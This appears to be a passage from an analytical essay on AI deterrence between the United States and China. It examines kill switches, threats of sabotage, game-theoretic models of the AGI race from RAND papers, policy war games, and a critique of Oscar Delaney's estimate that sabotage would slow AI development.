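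A switch of this kind would be stabilising in the two-step test. Suppose it always works and carries no risk of war, but a state that uses it loses its own chips, worth 40. If a violation has a 50% chance of bringing the rival dominance, which would be a loss of 100, the switch averts an expected loss of 50 and is worth using. If the chance is only 30%, the switch averts an expected loss of 30 and is not worth using, so neither side would use it over a minor suspicion.

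A state that depends less on AI, and would lose only 10 while its rival lost 40, might use the switch to gain an advantage even without a violation. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises this objection and adds that AI has no equivalent of the radar stations that detect a missile launch. The essay's main complaint is that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before the switch is used. In the scenario, the two presidents argue by telephone over a new training method. They "bargain and threaten" and eventually agree to ban it. A reply on behalf of the scenario's creators welcomes proposals for better institutions and maintains that transparency combined with the switch would still be better than the present race.

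Friedman thinks the exposed data centers would tempt each side to act first in a false alarm, since the centers would be valuable hostages, not weapons that survive an attack. He reports that the scenario's creators themselves put the chance that the agreement collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. They are right that agreed vulnerability is safer than secret sabotage in one respect, since both governments would know what an attack meant. But governments would have to decide in advance what they could demand, who would judge the evidence, and how a complying state could recover from a mistake.

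### Whether threats help or prevent cooperation

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would probably reject a voluntary halt unless someone could detect and stop violations. They also argue that threats can push reluctant states into agreements that benefit both sides, but Mazarr expects threats of sabotage to produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that a treaty would need strong enforcement, because leaders who understood the danger of the race might comply out of fear of war.

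Which side of the disagreement is right depends on how much a threat lowers a government's confidence that its rival will hold back. In the trust dilemma described earlier, racing alone was worth 2.5, and a government held back only if it was more than 80% sure that its rival would too. If a threat of sabotage cuts the value of racing alone to 1, the government needs to be only more than 50% sure. Suppose it was 65% sure before the threat, and so would have raced. It will now hold back if the threat lowers its confidence to 55%, but will still race if the threat lowers it to 40%.

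How a state makes the threat should therefore matter a great deal. Hackers found inside a laboratory's network would damage confidence and give the victim no assurance. A penalty that both governments had accepted, with mutual inspections, could raise confidence while making cheating less attractive. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that agreements need enforcement, but gives much less support to the idea that threats should come first. Some willingness to slow down has appeared without threats of sabotage. The policy researcher Tim Fist notes in the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said they would support having the option of a global slowdown.

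Rivals can also make agreements without much trust. *If you can't trust then verify* cites decades of nuclear deals with Moscow that assumed distrust. Friedman replies that the parties would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the initial declarations of compute. Monitoring can show that a state has complied, but it does not give the state a reason to keep complying once the balance of power has changed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) is more pessimistic about China, which it accuses of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent their enforcement.

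Rivals can also point to the United States' own record. After years of sanctions and sabotage, Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme and admit inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. Supporters of pressure can credit it with producing that agreement. Under a "snapback" rule, which Patell and Guest mention as a precedent for automatic penalties, a complaint of serious violation would restore United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. In 2018 a new American president left the agreement, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying, and Iran later expanded its enrichment far beyond the agreed limits. The snapback rule gave Iran a reason to comply, but the agreement had no comparable penalty for an American withdrawal.

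## What formal models, war games and estimates show

No government has yet had to decide whether to sabotage a rival that seemed close to superintelligence, so the evidence on how such a standoff would go is indirect. Some researchers have modeled it as mathematical games, others have run war games in which people play the governments, and Oscar Delaney has estimated the probability of each step.

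### The race as a game

Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a RAND paper, models the United States and China as players in a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but each country does better by choosing sabotage whatever its rival does, so both choose it. Root then adds the destabilising "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the standoff less stable. Finally, Root adds accumulating risks to both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. These could create conditions for them to cooperate to prevent proliferation.

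In Root's opening game, both sides carry out sabotage and end up worse off as a result. This is awkward for advocates of MAIM such as Hendrycks and Khoja, who hope that the prospect of sabotage will restrain both sides. Playing the game only once may exaggerate the problem, because a country that holds back can't earn restraint in return.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), another RAND study, analyses a simpler game without sabotage. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or accelerated development, which takes resources away from reducing risk. One country will develop AGI first and receive *A*, while the other will receive *B* from adopting it later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*, below one half. If either accelerates,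 both countries' payoffs fall by *c* to account for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

Let *M* be the average of *A* and *B*, and let *G* be (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), what a country gains on average by accelerating alone, not counting the shared cost. The expected payoffs below list Country 1's first and Country 2's second.

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
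|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | *M*; *M* | *M* − *G* − *c*; *M* + *G* − *c* |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | *M* + *G* − *c*; *M* − *G* − *c* | *M* − *c*; *M* − *c* |

If its rival is already accelerating, a country pays *c* whatever it does, so it gains by accelerating too. If its rival keeps to the baseline, it gains by accelerating only when

*G* > *c*

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, which makes *M* 60 and *G* 24. If *c* is 10, the payoffs are these:

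| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 60; 60 | 26; 74 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 74; 26 | 50; 50 |

Each country does better by accelerating, whether the other accelerates (50 against 26) or not (74 against 60). Both therefore end up with 50, when they would have had 60 if neither had accelerated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual acceleration is its only equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither country would gain by switching alone.

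If *c* is 40, a country that accelerates alone gets 44, which is less than the 60 from mutual restraint. But a country that holds back alone gets −4, while joining the race would give it 20. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are now both equilibria, and Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. A country does better by holding back only if it thinks its rival's chance of holding back is above 24/*c*. This threshold is 60% when *c* is 40 and 24% when *c* is 100. Greater shared danger therefore lowers the confidence a country needs in its rival's restraint, but a country that is sure its rival will race still does better by racing.

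A threat to sabotage any country that accelerated alone would raise *x*, the slower country's chance of being first. If *x* rose from 0.2 to 0.4, accelerating alone would gain a country only 8 before the shared cost, so even a *c* of 10 would make mutual restraint an equilibrium. This supports MAIM, though each country would still have to be more than 80% sure that the other would hold back.

### What the result depends on

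Somebody always develops AGI in this model, so "cooperation" means that both countries build it at the more careful pace. The model therefore cannot show whether a threat could support an agreement to stop.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments see the same benefits and risks. If they don't, one unworried government is enough to start the race. Suppose that China puts *c* at 40 and the United States puts it at 10. The United States will accelerate regardless of what China does, and if Chinese leaders know this, they will accelerate too.

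Another assumption is that two countries racing are no more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game. If the shared harm were 40 when one country accelerated and 70 when both did, a country facing an accelerating rival would get −4 by holding back and −10 by joining in. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. The result therefore depends heavily on how much danger a second reckless project would add, which is a question about AI safety that can't be settled with game theory.

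In practice governments can revise their plans, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. In one version, both keep to the baseline until either accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently, so the threatened punishment is a race. In an example, a country gets 3 in each round before AGI arrives if both keep to the baseline, 1 if both accelerate, and 5 if it accelerates alone. The other numbers are those of the prisoner's dilemma above, with *c* at 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, keeping the bargain is worth 87 and breaking it is worth 65. If the chance is 50%, keeping it is worth 63 and breaking it is still worth 65. The bargain fails once the chance exceeds about 43% a round, because a government that expects the game to end soon has little to fear from later punishment. Abraham and colleagues add that punishment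 works only if each country can detect the other's cheating.

Repeated play helps cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model, whereas Root finds that it makes competition worse. The two models may differ in how much carries over between rounds. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country that accelerates in one round is no more likely to be first in the next. If early gains compounded, as they would in an intelligence recursion, repeated play could give each side more reason to hurry.

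*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic than Root about whether a common danger can restrain a race. In a nuclear standoff, the more destructive a war would be, the more a state must expect to gain before it strikes first. But in the paper's AGI race, waiting does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, because the rival goes ahead anyway, so the severity of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. The same is true in the right-hand column of the payoff table, where Country 1 loses *c* whichever row it chooses.

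The paper assumes that the state that comes second cannot retaliate and will be dominated completely. If that state could sabotage the leader, it would have some influence over what happened while it waited, so the danger would matter to its decision again. On this view, MAIM is meant to provide the restraint that the race lacks. But sabotage that only delayed the leader would provide less restraint than a second strike does in a nuclear standoff.

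### What happens when people play the governments

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario, Two Moonshots. The players first learn from American intelligence that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company crosses a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI, and asks for direct government support. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the group recommends a course of action to the president.

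Players who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses, some of which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Players who emphasised safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it. The model by Abraham and colleagues depends on the same considerations, with a larger *A* − *B* favouring racing and a larger *c* favouring restraint. But the players disagreed despite having the same reports, which counts against the model's assumption that two governments with the same information will see the same risks.

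The players in Two Moonshots also had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and wanted the government to be able to find out quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes the same difficulty in an exercise about Chinese AGI. Participants played American agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors such as China. They struggled to verify the incomplete and uncertain information they received and to settle on a proportionate response. Players in the exercise that CNAS recommended, on when and how to stop China from developing AGI, would probably have the same problem.

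Two Moonshots tests what Americans would advise, so it can't show how China would react. In his MIRI essay, Abecassis describes tabletop games with both American and Chinese players, "Superintelligence Rising" and "AI 2027". The players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed both sides. Abecassis had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development in a game, but he calls his experience a limited sample and does not say how many games it covers.

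This resembles the mutual sabotage in Root's opening game. The players treated sabotage as a routine part of competing and kept competing. If both sides worked at 80% of normal speed, a two-year project would take two and a half years, and the side that was ahead would still finish first. The extra six months might help researchers make AI safer, but the weaker side would still fear domination.

Other games have been less stable. *The Manhattan Trap* mentions a war game of a race to superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly turn to direct military conflict. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one set in 2026, where the American team blocked all chip exports to China and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. The players had to accept this judgement about how China would behave, though it may well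 have been sensible. Whoever sets the rules of a sabotage game likewise decides how much damage each attack does, so if the designers believe that sabotage only causes delay, the game's results will reflect that belief.

The small number of games is a further problem. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. Suppose that sabotage stopped no project in 25 independent games. Sabotage's true success rate in games of that design could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence. With only six games, it could be as high as 39%. Real exercises are less informative because they often share designers, rules or players. The *AI 2027* exercises also helped shape the scenario, so a later game based on it can't count as independent confirmation.

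Researchers could get much larger samples by letting AI systems play. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a war game in which AI players controlled two nuclear-armed countries with a long and bitter border dispute. They conclude that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation in such games. It might come from the situation, the instructions or the models' training text. Until researchers can separate these causes, even a thousand runs could all share the same bias.

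These exercises are better at revealing options and confusions than at measuring probabilities, because players can order a missile strike without risking the loss of a city. If players repeatedly fail to agree on whether a rival has AGI, officials would do well to decide in advance what evidence they would accept.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney estimated in December 2025 how likely a standoff of this kind is to slow AI down. He assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotaging, and he breaks the question into three claims:

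1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. If China does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

He uses "nearly all its power" to mean that the Communist Party has fallen or China is no longer a great power. He puts the first figure at 70% because he expects China's awareness of AI to grow, though its establishment may find forecasts of total dominance hard to accept. For the second, he weighs a strong strategic case for attacking against the psychological and institutional difficulty of doing so. For the third, he expects that a determined China could do real damage without nuclear weapons, and that the United States would badly want to avoid a major war.

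Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. Changing the figures by ten percentage points moves the result as follows:

| Figure changed | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose its power (70%) | 21.6% | 28.8% |
| China attacks (60%) | 21.0% | 29.4% |
| The United States backs down (60%) | 21.0% | 29.4% |
| All three together | 15.0% | 39.2% |

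No single figure matters much on its own, but someone slightly more doubtful than Delaney at every step would get 15%, and someone slightly more confident 39%. No data could show who is right.

The other 75% covers three outcomes: a 30% chance that China never expects to lose its power, a 28% chance that it expects to but either holds back or attacks with too little effect, and a 17% chance that it attacks effectively but the United States refuses to back down. Delaney describes his 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months, but his second claim requires a delay of that length. By his own definitions, the chance of such a delay is therefore 42% (25% plus 17%), and 25% is the chance that the United States also gives way.

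The 25% figure is also not the chance that deterrence works. If American leaders foresaw an attack and gave up the race, China would have no need to attack, so the second claim would be false even though the threat had succeeded completely. Delaney notes that if officials thought an attack very likely and expected to yield to it, the best American strategy might be not to race visibly in the first place. His calculation does not count this outcome separately.

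Delaney multiplies the figures on the basis that the claims are "largely independent". He doesn't need them to be, because he defines each figure as the probability of a claim given that the earlier ones are true. In practice, such estimates are hard to make. Someone who has settled on 60% for a Chinese attack may forget to estimate the American response on the assumption that China was alarmed enough to attack.

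The claims are connected. Delaney points out that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so attacks should be more common where American leaders seem likely to yield. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, the three figures are 90%, 80% and 80%, and in the other they are 50%, 40% and 40%. The averages are still 70%, 60% and 60%, but the chance that all three claims hold is about 33%.

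The connection could also go the other way. Clear evidence that superintelligence would bring dominance would alarm China, but it would also make the United States less willing to give it up. If the figures were 90%, 80% and 40% in one future and 50%, 40% and 80% in the other, the averages would again be the same, but the result would be about 22%. Rendall and colleagues think the effects of superintelligence on world politics are very hard to predict because uncertainty about the technology interacts with uncertainty about how societies will respond, an interaction that the single figure of 25% leaves out.

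Delaney treats whether such a standoff would be desirable as a separate question, which depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe with and without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. His figures allow a rough comparison. If one in ten of the cases where the United States refuses to back down ended in nuclear war, the chance of war would be about 1.7%, compared with a 25% chance that the United States gives way and AI development slows. Leaving other costs aside, the standoff would then be preferable to an unhindered American race only if a nuclear war were less than about 15 times as bad as the slowdown was good. If half of those cases ended in nuclear war, the limit would be about three times.
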